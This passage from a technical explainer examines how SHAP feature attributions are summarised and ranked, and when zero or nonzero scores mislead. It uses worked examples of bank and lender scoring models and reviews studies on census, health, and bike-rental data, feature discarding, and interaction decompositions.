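Suppose the bank adds two such features to its model. A past bankruptcy subtracts 10 points, and 3 per cent of applicants have one. Owning a home adds 1.4 points, and half of the applicants do. The global scores are 2 × 10 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.58 for bankruptcy and 2 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 for home ownership, so home ownership ranks higher. For an applicant with a bankruptcy, however, the SHAP values are −9.7 for the bankruptcy and +0.7 or −0.7 for home ownership. Bankruptcy's SHAP value is therefore about 14 times as large in magnitude for this applicant, although bankruptcy ranks lower globally.

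Other summaries of the same SHAP values rank the two features differently.

| Summary | Past bankruptcy | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mean squared value | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Range (largest minus smallest) | 10 | 1.4 |
| 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | 0 | 1.4 |
| Share of applicants for whom it outweighs the other | 3% | 97% |

The mean squared value puts bankruptcy well ahead because squaring gives large values extra weight. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* lists the mean squared value and the mean absolute value as the two most common global summaries. Since the SHAP values average to zero, their mean square equals their variance.

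The range is large for any feature that has a large effect on at least one person, which makes it very sensitive to errors. Suppose one applicant in 100,000 earns $90,000 but enters the amount in cents. The model then receives an income of $9 million, and its SHAP value is about +4,470. The range for income rises by thousands of points, while the mean absolute value rises by less than 0.05. The mean squared value more than doubles, from 156 to about 356.

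Cutting off the top and bottom 5 per cent removes such errors, but it also removes real effects on small groups. The percentile range for bankruptcy is zero because more than 95 per cent of applicants have the same SHAP value, +0.3. If 6 per cent of applicants had a bankruptcy instead of 3 per cent, the range would jump from 0 to 10. The percentile range is good for finding effects on sizeable groups, but the cut-off determines how large a group must be for its effect to show.

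Counting how often a feature is among a person's largest attributions can identify features that matter for many people. With more features, one might count how often each is in the top three. An extreme value can add at most one person to the count. However, the count ignores how far apart the attributions are, so a feature that is a close fourth for everybody scores zero, while a distant third scores 100 per cent. Adding an unrelated feature to the model can also change the count by pushing another out of the top three.

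None of these summaries recovers the direction of a feature's effect. A signed median, which Clarify offers as an option, can even mislead readers about it. The median SHAP value for missed payments is +4 because 80 per cent of the bank's applicants have none, although missed payments can only lower a score.

### Rankings of census and health data

*Summarize with Caution*, by Alex Okeson and colleagues, compared four of these summaries: the mean absolute value, the range, the 5th-to-95th percentile range and how often a feature ranked in the top three. Their first model used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year.

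Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. These losses could be data errors or a real characteristic of the population. A developer who saw only the default ranking, by mean absolute SHAP, would have had little reason to check.

Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, scoring 0.73 against 0.43 for hours worked per week. But it was among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for hours worked. Its higher average came from larger effects on fewer people. Concluding that capital gain mattered more for a typical person would be an ecological fallacy, an inference from a group's average to its individual members.

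The second model used data from NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death. The local scores for red and white blood cell counts both had large ranges, but only the white cell count also ranked high by the percentile range. It therefore had large effects for a substantial group of people, whereas a few outliers may explain the range for red cells.

*Explainable AI for Trees* reports a similar pattern in mortality data. The beeswarm plot had long tails for many medical tests, so features with low global importance could be extremely important for particular patients. These rare, large effects always raised the predicted risk. The paper attributes this to there being many ways to die unusually early when a measurement is out of range, but few ways to live unusually long. A chart of mean absolute values doesn't show whether the effects raise or lower the risk.

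### How developers used the rankings

Before their main study, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers in the summer of 2020 about how they used such tools. The developers worked in fields such as medicine, finance and retail, and nine had used SHAP. All ten said they used global rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, though the interviewers had not set out to study them. The developers used these rankings to check whether a model relied on sensible features, choose features for closer study and explain models to other people.

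Many of them already knew about the problems. One called the feature ranking "somewhat arbitrary" but thought it could still show whether a model relied on reasonable features. Some complained that the average did not account for rare features with a large influence.

Seven of the ten took part in the main study, in sessions of about an hour. Four examined the census model, and the other three, who regularly worked with medical data, examined the health model. Each participant first saw a notebook with the default ranking, a beeswarm plot and a scatter plot for every feature. A second notebook added rankings by the other three summaries. With each notebook, participants described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field and what they would do next to look for bugs.

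With the first notebook, most participants concentrated on the top few features, typically three to five. With the second, three looked for features that ranked high on every list, and five looked for disagreements between the lists. One noticed that capital gain ranked high by the mean but not by frequency in the top three, and attributed this to outliers. Another looked into diastolic blood pressure after seeing the top-three frequencies, and found a group of patients with readings below 20. Such readings are hardly realistic and were probably missing or mistyped values.

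The extra rankings also made participants less certain. One said they had "broadened my confidence intervals" on the importance of each feature, and another no longer knew which ranking to trust. The first notebook had already contained the full distributions in beeswarm and scatter plots, but these had not reduced participants' confidence in the default ranking.

Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this loss of confidence, since they considered the default ranking too simple. The study did not test whether participants understood the models better, and their loss of confidence is only weak evidence that they did. All seven saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of their doubt may have come from looking at the same model and answering the same questions a second time. The notebooks also listed possible uses for each summary, and participants generally followed those suggestions.

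The most common complaint was about time. One participant said that people in industry are often so short of time that they might ignore the additional rankings. Okeson and colleagues think practice might reduce the problem, since the participants were new to the rankings and used them for less than an hour. They also acknowledge that seven experienced users and two datasets are a narrow basis for conclusions about developers in general. The interviews show that comparing summaries can expose suspicious data, but not how often this would happen in ordinary work.

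### Current defaults

In 2026, the mean absolute value is still the usual default.

- SHAP's *bar plot* shows it for each feature. Users can also ask for separate bars for groups, such as men and women.
- The documentation of SHAP's *beeswarm plot* warns that the default order gives more weight to broad average impact than to rare but large effects. It suggests sorting by the largest absolute value to find the latter, which would put bankruptcy (9.7) far above home ownership (0.7).
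- The R package shapviz draws a bar chart of average absolute values unless the user asks for a beeswarm plot, according to shapviz's *SHAP Importance Plots*.
- InterpretML's *Group Importances* describes the same default for that package's own models. The alternative is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest contribution, which may reflect very few cases.
- Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* describes global importance as a single percentage per feature, where a higher percentage means more impact.

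Clarify, which is now closed to new customers, also defaults to the mean absolute value, with the mean square and the median as options. It leaves the local SHAP values out of its results by default, so a user who later wants to see their distribution has to run the analysis again.

Sampling error can also change a ranking. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, the number with a bankruptcy would usually be between 20 and 40, which gives the feature a score between about 0.39 and 0.77, so chance could rank the feature above or below home ownership. Until this year there was no method for calculating a confidence interval for a mean absolute SHAP value, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, which provides one.

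Errors in the local values no longer cancel once their signs are removed. If a feature's true SHAP value is zero for everyone, but each estimate is too high or too low by 0.2, the feature gets a global score of 0.2. The absolute value also has a sharp corner at zero, where standard correction methods fail. The paper replaces the corner with a smooth curve that gets sharper as the sample grows. The resulting interval concerns the true relationship between the features and the outcome rather than one trained model. It describes uncertainty about the average, so it could be very narrow even if the feature's effects differed greatly between people.

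Combining several models does not help with rare features either. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) computed mean absolute SHAP values for a logistic regression and two tree-based models and used them to build a consensus ranking. This can reduce dependence on the quirks of one model, but a feature with a large effect on only a few cases may still have a low average in all three.

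Practitioners often use these averages to decide which features to discard, according to Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. If the bank kept home ownership and removed bankruptcy because of its lower score, applicants with a bankruptcy would gain ten points relative to everyone else.

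## Whether a zero score means an unused feature

Anyone who discards a feature because its SHAP values are zero is assuming that the model does not use it. A zero for a single person doesn't show this, even in the bank's linear model. An applicant who earns exactly the average, $60,000, has a SHAP value of zero for income, although another thousand dollars would add half a point to the score. A mean absolute SHAP value of zero is much stronger evidence, but the model may still use the feature. Conversely, a feature can have a large SHAP value for an applicant whose score would stay the same whatever value that feature took.

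### Zero on all the real data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model with two features in which every real case lies on a ring. The first feature's marginal SHAP value is zero for all of these cases. Yet two cases on opposite sides of the ring can have the same value of the second feature but different predictions, so dropping the first feature would change some predictions.

A grid of nine cells is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose each feature can be 1, 2 or 3, and only the four combinations in bold occur, all equally often. Each cell contains the model's prediction for that combination.

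| | First feature = 1 | First feature = 2 | First feature = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feature = 3 | −3 | **0** | 3 |
| Second feature = 2 | **1** | 0 | **−1** |
| Second feature = 1 | −3 | **0** | 3 |

When the second feature is 2, the prediction for a real case is 1 or −1, depending on the first feature. This example uses the case with a prediction of 1. The average prediction over the real cases is 0. If the first feature comes first in Shapley's order, the calculation fills in the second from the population, where it is 2 half the time and 1 or 3 otherwise. The expected prediction then falls from 0 to ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1. If the first feature comes last, the second is already fixed at 2, and the expected prediction rises from 0 to 1.

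The fall and the rise average to zero. The signs are reversed in the case with a prediction of −1, and every step is zero in the other two real cases, so the first feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 0. The second feature's SHAP value is +1 in one case and −1 in another, although the feature itself equals 2 in both.

This is possible because the marginal value function uses the model's predictions in the four corners. No real case falls in the corners, so a model could predict anything there without losing accuracy on real data. The conditional value function never uses those predictions. With it, the first feature's SHAP values in the middle row would be +1 and −1, and the second feature's would be 0.

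Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. SHAP values are weighted sums of the model's outputs, so requiring them to be zero on the real data gives a set of linear equations. The program then maximises the difference between two outputs whose inputs differ only in the first feature. The terms in these sums are unlikely to cancel exactly by chance in an ordinary trained model, but someone who wanted to hide a feature could make them cancel. Slack and colleagues had already made an unfair model look fair by exploiting a model's behaviour outside the data.

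### Shuffling the columns

The support is the set of inputs that can occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as every combination of feature values that each occur in the data, even if they never occur together. In the grid, this is all nine cells. They prove that a model ignores a feature throughout the extended support if and only if the feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point in it. Real cases belong to the extended support, so dropping such a feature does not change any real prediction.

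For two features the proof is short. Let $g(x_1)$ be the average prediction when the first feature is fixed at $x_1$, $h(x_2)$ the average when the second is fixed at $x_2$, and $c$ the overall average. The first feature's SHAP value is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[g(x_1)-c\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1,x_2)-h(x_2)\bigr].$$

If this is zero for every combination, then $f(x_1,x_2)=h(x_2)+c-g(x_1)$. Averaging both sides over the second feature gives $g(x_1)$ on the left and a constant minus $g(x_1)$ on the right, so $g(x_1)$ must be constant. The prediction then depends only on the second feature. On the ring, the averaging step fails because the equation holds only for combinations that occur.

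With more features, the proof also splits the SHAP value into an average over sets that include the feature and an average over sets that don't. The second average cannot depend on the feature, so if the two are equal, the first cannot either. The paper then uses the theory of Lie algebras to show that the model itself cannot depend on the feature, which is the difficult part of the proof.

In practice scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose the predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the features are independent, with the same individual distributions as in the data. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value in this artificial population is at most ε, some function *g* that ignores the feature satisfies

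$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X^*)-g(X^*))^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon,$$

where $X^*$ is a random member of the artificial population and *d* is the number of features. This is a weak guarantee when there are many features. A constant prediction of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so its mean squared error is at most 1/4 for any model. The theorem improves on that only if ε is below 1/(4*d*²), which for 20 features is 0.000625.

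A third theorem concerns KernelSHAP, the most popular method of estimating SHAP values. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the model's expected predictions for different sets of features. There was no known limit on how far its estimates could be from the true SHAP values, so a small estimate might not have guaranteed anything about the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a result about the estimates themselves. The bound becomes *d*²(ε + η), where η is the distance between the computed scores and those KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. They cite earlier work in which η was small.

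The remedy needs no change to the software:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately. Every feature keeps its values, but the rows no longer describe real cases.
2. Use the shuffled rows both as background data and as the cases to explain.
3. Run KernelSHAP on them.
4. Average the absolute values of the feature's scores.

In the grid, a quarter of the shuffled rows are in the corners, where the first feature's SHAP value is +2 or −2. The value is zero in the other cells, so the new mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 and the feature stays in the model.

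The drawback is that the scores now describe how the model treats inputs that may never occur, such as a $200,000 income with the savings of someone who earns $20,000. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes the same problem in dynamical systems, where filling in variables independently typically produces states that the system cannot reach. The approximate theorem also has this limitation, because its error is an average over shuffled rows. If only one shuffled row in a hundred resembles a real case, a mean squared error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 1 on every real case.

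Shuffling can also make a feature look important when no real prediction depends on it. Suppose the grid model predicted 0 for all four real cases and kept its values in the corners. Dropping the first feature would be harmless, but the feature's mean absolute SHAP value would be 0.75 on shuffled data and 0.375 even on the real data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, because better methods exist. In the scientific papers they reviewed, researchers mostly used the rankings to choose features for closer study, such as the top 4 of 32 in work on wastewater treatment. A false zero matters less when choosing features to study than when removing them, but a feature hidden by cancellation would still be missing from the list.

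### Credit for a feature that played no part

A non-zero SHAP value can be misleading even if the features are independent and every combination of them occurs. Suppose a lender scores small loans on income and large loans on savings. The model returns $x_1$ (income) when $x_3$ (loan size relative to a threshold) is negative, and $x_2$ (savings) otherwise. Income and savings are measured in points above or below their means, and half of all applicants want a small loan.

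One applicant for a small loan has an income of +2 points and savings of +8 points. The score is 2, and the average score is 0.

| Known features | Expected score | For this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | $x_1/2$ | 1 |
| Savings | $x_2/2$ | 4 |
| Loan size | 0 | 0 |
| Income and savings | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 5 |
| Income and loan size | $x_1$ | 2 |
| Savings and loan size | 0 | 0 |
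| All three | $x_1$ | 2 |

Savings add $x_2/2$ to the expected score before the loan size is known and nothing afterwards. Savings come before loan size in half of all orders, so their SHAP value is $x_2/4$. Income adds $x_1/2$ before the loan size is known and $x_1$ afterwards, which averages to $3x_1/4$. Loan size gets the remainder, $(x_1-x_2)/4$.

For this applicant, the SHAP values are +1.5 for income, +2 for savings and −1.5 for loan size. Savings has the highest value, although the lender would have given the same 2 points to someone with no savings.

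In *Regional Explanations*, Salim Amoukou and Nicolas Brunel prove that this can happen in any model that divides the inputs into rectangular regions and uses a different linear formula in each. They assume independent features, so the choice between marginal and conditional value functions makes no difference. Let $a_{j,k}$ be the coefficient of feature *j* in region *k*. If feature *j* does not help to define the regions, their formula reduces to

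$$\phi_j=(x_j-\mu_j)\sum_k q_k\,a_{j,k}.$$

The weight $q_k$ is the probability that a point falls in region *k* if it keeps the person's values for the features that come before *j* in a random order and the rest of its values are drawn from the population. The weights sum to one. The formula for a linear model is the special case with a single region. For the lender, the weights are 3/4 for small loans and 1/4 for large ones. A feature that helps define the regions has a further term, because learning its value can change which regions are possible.

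Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP can give importance to features that are irrelevant both locally and globally. However, they use "globally irrelevant" to mean only that a feature does not help to define the regions. If a feature also has a coefficient of zero in every region, the formula gives it a SHAP value of zero, so the theorem concerns features that the model uses for other people.

They also tested the methods on a model with six features, one of which acts as a switch. The model adds two of the other features when the switch is negative and a different two when it is positive. Leaving out the switch, they measured what share of the two active features each method ranked in its top two. SHAP found 41 per cent and LIME 53 per cent. SHAP's result is surprisingly poor, since picking two of the remaining five features at random would find 40 per cent. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4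 and the uniformly distributed features of this test, exact SHAP values should find about 80 per cent. The theorem can explain some of the errors, but probably not most.

They base their criticism of LIME on simulations and prove no corresponding theorem. In the simulations, LIME gave non-zero coefficients to features that did not affect the predictions being explained. A narrow enough neighbourhood around the small-loan applicant would contain only other small loans, and a linear fit there would correctly give savings a coefficient of zero. But the analyst has to choose the width without knowing where the model's behaviour changes. On German credit data with 1,000 cases and 20 features, halving the width reversed the sign of 20 per cent of the coefficients. Amoukou and Brunel propose computing importance separately for groups of similar cases instead.

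### The score as a contrast

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it divides the gap between one person's prediction and the population average, and doesn't claim to describe the model's behaviour near that person. Half of the lender's population has a score based on savings. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separately define what it means for a model to ignore a feature everywhere, to ignore it near one input, and to have zero slope in it at that input. They argue against comparing methods that test for different kinds of irrelevance. The model ignores savings near the small-loan applicant, but not everywhere.

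When the SHAP values are computed against one reference person at a time, savings get a value of zero if that person is another small-loan applicant, and half the difference between the two people's savings if that person is a large-loan applicant. The average over everyone is $x_2/4$, which comes entirely from the comparisons with large-loan applicants. If the lender used only small-loan applicants as background data, the SHAP values would be +2 for income and 0 for the other two features.

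This reply is right about the arithmetic and gives the lender a sensible way to choose the background data, but it does not make the original scores suitable for a letter to the applicant. Even in a comparison with a large-loan applicant, this person's savings affect neither of the two actual scores. The savings get credit only because they affect the score of an imaginary application that combines them with the other person's loan size. The applicant would reasonably take "+2 for savings" to mean that the savings had helped.

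In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) tested how much such imaginary cases can affect a local score. They simulated three groups of patients, with 1,000 in group A and 5,000 each in B and C. In the first dataset, every patient's outcome was the first feature plus 0.2 times the second. In the second dataset, A and B kept this formula, but group C had a different one that included the product of the two features.

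The researchers then explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where nothing had changed. In the first dataset, both features had positive SHAP values. In the second dataset, the SHAP value of the first feature was higher and that of the second feature was negative. LIME's scores changed less. The results were similar for trained neural networks and for the exact formulas, so errors in training cannot be the main cause of the changes.

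The effect can be large in the lender's model. If the lender multiplies savings by 10 when scoring large loans, the small-loan applicant's score is still 2, but the SHAP value for savings rises from +2 to +20 and the value for loan size falls from −1.5 to −19.5.

Someone who wants a contrast with the population should expect some change, because the population's scores have changed. For a local question, however, dependence on the population is a serious defect. Gajewski and colleagues propose VARSHAP, which removes this dependence by making small random changes around the case itself. It then uses Shapley's rule to divide the variance of the resulting predictions among the features, so a feature is important if fixing it makes the predictions less variable. In their experiment, VARSHAP also gave more stable scores than SHAP.

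VARSHAP does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, since for a linear model its scores depend on the squares of the coefficients. The analyst also has to choose the size of the random changes, as with LIME's neighbourhood. In tests on three real datasets, the best versions of VARSHAP ranked 3.39 on average among eight variants, compared with 3.74 for KernelSHAP with sampled background data. VARSHAP did better on measures of stability and simplicity, but KernelSHAP ranked first on several measures of faithfulness, which test whether the features with high scores affect the predictions.

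### Zero for the feature that decides

Both errors can occur in a single prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the prediction is 1. If the first is 0, the prediction is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1.

When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the prediction, and changing the second would make no difference. The average prediction is 3/4. Learning the first feature raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. If the second feature is already known, the expected prediction is 5/4, and learning the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. The gain and loss cancel, so the first feature's SHAP value is 0, while the second's is 1/4.

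This does not contradict the theorem on the extended support, which requires zeros at every input. Here the score is zero at one input because the feature raises the expected prediction in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The feature still has an effect at that input.

In *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva give a more concrete example. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will join. It always predicts 1 for honours students. Among other students, it predicts 0 for those who don't study arts, 4 for arts students from non-urban households and 7 for arts students from urban households. The calculation treats all combinations of the features as equally likely.

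For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, the SHAP values are 0 for honours status, +0.08 for the household and −0.5 for the field of study. If the predictions for arts students without honours change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, and the rule for honours students stays the same, this student's values become +0.28 for honours, +0.03 for the household and −0.22 for the field. Honours status moves from last place to first by magnitude.

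These numbers come from comparing the prediction with the population average. That average falls from about 1.42 to 0.92, so a prediction of 1 is below average in the first version and above average in the second. But a student who asks what determined the prediction would want to know that honours status was enough, and neither set of scores makes that clear.

Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance through sufficient sets of features, which Bassan and colleagues use to compare local and global explanations. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. By this definition, only honours status is relevant here. Huang and Marques-Silva searched all non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features and found none in which every relevant feature scored zero and every irrelevant feature had a nonzero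 score, although less extreme mismatches were common. Such a complete reversal requires a richer set of inputs or outputs, as in the college's model.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's rule but changing the value function to 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the college, honours scores 1 and the other features score 0. For the lender's small-loan applicant, income and loan size score 1/2 each and savings scores 0. These scores don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or by how many points.

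Létoffé and colleagues compared an approximate version of this score with SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring how similar the tops of the two rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1. When SHAP's ranking used absolute values, the average similarity was 0.84 for iris flowers, 0.31 for census data and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They describe the results as showing essentially no correlation, which fits the digit images much better than the iris data. A low similarity doesn't show which ranking is wrong, since the two scores measure different things.

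A simpler check for one person is an ICE curve, which varies only one feature. For the small-loan applicant, the curve is flat for savings and rises with income. But ICE curves can miss features that substitute for each other. For example, an applicant might have both a guarantor and collateral when the lender requires only one of them. Removing either one leaves the approval unchanged, so both curves are flat, although removing both would lead to a rejection. If the two features are independent and half of all applicants have each, the average approval rate is 3/4, and SHAP divides the remaining 1/4 equally between them.

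## Interactions as a source of disagreement

The guarantor and the collateral interact, because the value of one depends on whether the applicant has the other. ICE curves and SHAP values give these two features different scores because the two methods count the interaction differently. Global scores differ from one another for the same reason. Writing the model as a sum in which each interaction is a separate term helps show how.

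### Writing a model as a sum

A functional decomposition writes a prediction as a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair of features, and so on up to a single term for all of them:

$$f(x)=f_\emptyset+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)+\dots+f_D(x).$$

The one-feature terms are called main effects, and the larger terms are interactions.

The constant is the average prediction. For a feature's main effect, one fixes that feature, averages the prediction over background values of the others and subtracts the constant. For a pair, one fixes both features, averages over the rest and subtracts the constant and both main effects:

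$$f_j(x_j)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_j,X_{-j})\bigr]-f_\emptyset,\qquad f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_j,x_k,X_{-jk})\bigr]-f_j(x_j)-f_k(x_k)-f_\emptyset.$$

The same applies to larger groups. These averages are the values of SHAP's marginal value function, so Shapley values can be computed from the terms alone.

For the lender who requires a guarantor or collateral, the constant is the approval rate, 3/4. A guarantor raises the expected approval to 1, so its main effect is +1/4. Collateral has the same main effect. For an applicant with both, the constant and the two main effects add up to 5/4, but the prediction is 1. The interaction term is therefore −1/4, which is negative because either feature makes the other unnecessary.

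A model has many possible decompositions, since adding $x_1$ to a main effect and subtracting it from a pair's term changes no prediction. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) require that, for any group of features, the terms involving any of them sum to zero when averaged over the group's background values. They prove that only the terms defined above satisfy this condition.

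### Three ways to count an interaction

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) shows that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance use the same terms with different weights. The sums in the table run over every group *S* that contains feature *j*, including the group with only *j*.

| Method | Local score of feature *j* | Global score | Weight of an interaction |
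|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $f_j$ | Variance of the local score | None |
| SHAP | $\sum_{S\ni j} f_S/\lvert S\rvert$ | Mean square of the local score | An equal share for each feature |
| Permutation importance | $\sum_{S\ni j} f_S$ | Mean square of the local score | Full weight for each feature |

A partial dependence curve averages over all the other features, which leaves only the main effect and the constant. Permutation importance replaces a feature's values with random ones, which disrupts every term that contains the feature. SHAP reveals features one at a time and assigns each whole interaction term to whichever of its features is revealed last. Each of these features comes last equally often, so on average they get equal shares of the term.

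For the applicant with both a guarantor and collateral, the guarantor's local score is 1/4 by partial dependence, 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 by SHAP and 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 by permutation. The zero matches this applicant's ICE curve for the guarantor, which is flat.

The disagreement is greatest when a model consists only of an interaction. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ICE curve for $x_1$ rises when $x_2$ is 1 and falls when $x_2$ is −1. The partial dependence curve averages the two, so it is flat at zero. Both main effects are therefore zero, and the interaction term is the whole prediction, $x_1x_2$. SHAP gives each feature half of the product, +0.5 or −0.5, while the local permutation score is the whole product, +1 or −1. If global importance is the mean of the squared local scores, the importance of $x_1$ is 0 by partial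 dependence, 0.25 by SHAP and 1 by permutation.

None of these scores is a mistake. The score of 0 fits because knowing only $x_1$ gives no better guess than the average prediction, and the score of 1 fits because $x_1$ completely determines the prediction once $x_2$ is known.

The exact numbers depend on Laberge and colleagues' definitions. They square SHAP values to simplify the mathematics, whereas the usual mean absolute SHAP value would be 0.5. Their permutation score measures the change in the prediction rather than the increase in error, and they average over the random replacements before squaring. If the outcome equals the prediction plus unrelated noise, ordinary permutation importance with squared error would be 2 here. Half the time, the replacement differs from the original value, which changes the prediction by 2 and adds 4 to the squared error. With independent features, the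 ordinary score is always twice theirs, so both scores rank the features the same way.

When features are independent, the terms of the decomposition are uncorrelated, so each squared score is a weighted sum of the terms' variances. An interaction between *k* features contributes none of its variance to the squared partial dependence score, 1/*k*² of it to the squared SHAP score and all of it to the squared permutation score. The partial dependence score is therefore never larger than the SHAP score, which is never larger than the permutation score, and the three are equal only if the feature has no interactions.

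In a model with both main effects and interactions, the choice can change the ranking. Consider the lender who scores small loans on income and large loans on savings, where income and savings each have a variance of 1.

| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Savings | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Loan size | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Loan size determines which of the other two features affects the prediction, but it has no main effect. It therefore appears irrelevant under partial dependence, yet it ties for first under permutation importance.

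Laberge and colleagues found a similar case in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict hourly bike rentals in Washington. The working-day feature ranked second by permutation and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance by partial dependence. Hiabu and colleagues also found no main effect for this feature when they fitted a different tree-based model to bike-rental data. On working days, their model predicted more rentals in the morning but fewer at night and around noon, so the differences cancelled out in the average.

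Laberge and colleagues use decision trees to split the data into regions with weaker interactions. For those who prefer to explain the whole population at once, they recommend showing all three scores together, since a large gap between them is a sign of interactions.

### A main effect that cancels an interaction

Hiabu and colleagues showed that one decomposition gives both partial dependence curves and marginal SHAP values. The curve for feature *j* is $f_\emptyset+f_j$. The SHAP value is $f_j$ plus half of every pair term that includes *j*, a third of every three-feature term that includes *j*, and so on. A feature's SHAP value can therefore be zero even when the feature has a main effect.

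One example is the model $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. The average prediction is 0.6, twice the correlation. For a person with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-0.7$, the partial dependence at $x_1=1$ is 1, so the main effect of the first feature is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The interaction term is 2 × 1 × (−0.7) + 0.6 = −0.8, and half of it, −0.4, is assigned to the first feature. The first feature's SHAP value is therefore 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

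Hiabu and colleagues call this zero misleading, because the first feature clearly affects the prediction. The SHAP value alone shows neither the feature's average effect nor its effect for this person. On the partial dependence curve, one more unit of $x_1$ raises the average prediction by 1, but it would change this person's prediction by 1 + 2 × (−0.7) = −0.4.

Interactions can make local and global attributions disagree even when features are uncorrelated. Suppose the two features in this model are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is then $x_1+x_1x_2$, which is zero for everyone with $x_2=-1$, half of the population. Yet changing $x_1$ from −1 to 1 for those people lowers the prediction from 0 to −2.

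The cancellation also reduces the global score. The mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is 1, because it averages values of size 2 with zeros. Hiabu and colleagues suggest adding the absolute sizes of the main effect and the interaction shares before averaging, which gives 2. This prevents opposite terms from cancelling, but they acknowledge that the method still lacks the kind of theoretical justification that other importance scores have.

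### Local explanations that list every interaction

Hiabu and colleagues draw a broader conclusion: "A local interpretation that explicitly considers all interactions is a global interpretation." They call an explanation global if the score for a group of features depends only on the values of those features, and local if the score may also depend on a person's other features.

For the small-loan applicant with an income of +2 and savings of +8, the main effects are +1 for income and +4 for savings. Interactions with loan size add 1 for income and subtract 4 for savings. The average score and the other terms are 0, so the total is 2, which matches the applicant's score.

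Anyone else with savings of +8 has the same main effect of +4, whatever their income or loan size, and anyone who also has a small loan has the same interaction of −4. The SHAP value for savings of +8 does not apply to everyone with those savings, because it is +2 with a small loan and +6 with a large one.

But this applicant's list contains only one value of each function, so it doesn't show what savings of +3 would contribute or what would happen with a large loan. The claim is true of the functions that produce the list, but not of one person's list.

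The claim is also not very informative about interactions between many features. In a model with 20 features, a term that contains all of them applies only to people with identical values. It still counts as global under the definition, because it depends only on the features in its group. Hiabu and colleagues themselves say that a global interpretation is feasible only if the model is built from terms with few features.

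A prediction can have more than one complete explanation. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that a value function produces a decomposition if the value of a group of features depends only on the features in that group and the value of all the features together equals the prediction. Marginal and conditional value functions both meet these conditions, so each gives a different complete explanation of the same prediction.

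Bordt and von Luxburg also define *n*-Shapley values, a series of explanations between SHAP and the full decomposition that score groups of up to *n* features. At *n* = 1 they are SHAP values, and when *n* is the number of features they are the terms of the decomposition. They were tested on a model that predicts a person's income from ten features by comparing that person with similar people. People of the same age could have different SHAP values for age, so the values were scattered when plotted against age. As *n* rose to ten, the scores for age alone moved onto a single curve. The scatter had come from interactions between age and other features, which SHAP includes in the score for age.

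### One local game and two global ones

Even with the complete decomposition, one has to choose what a global score should measure. Fumagalli and colleagues define three games, which are rules that assign a value to each group of features.

The local game uses the value function from SHAP, which is the expected prediction for one person. The global sensitivity game uses the value function from Shapley effects, which is the variance of the expected prediction across the population. In the global risk game, as in SAGE, a group of features has a higher value if knowing them lowers the expected loss.

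In each game, Fumagalli and colleagues call what a feature adds on its own its pure effect, its Shapley value its partial effect, and what it adds when all the other features are already known its full effect. SHAP values, Shapley effects and SAGE values are therefore the partial effects in the three games. Pure effects in the local game with a marginal value function give partial dependence, and permutation importance is a full effect in the risk game.

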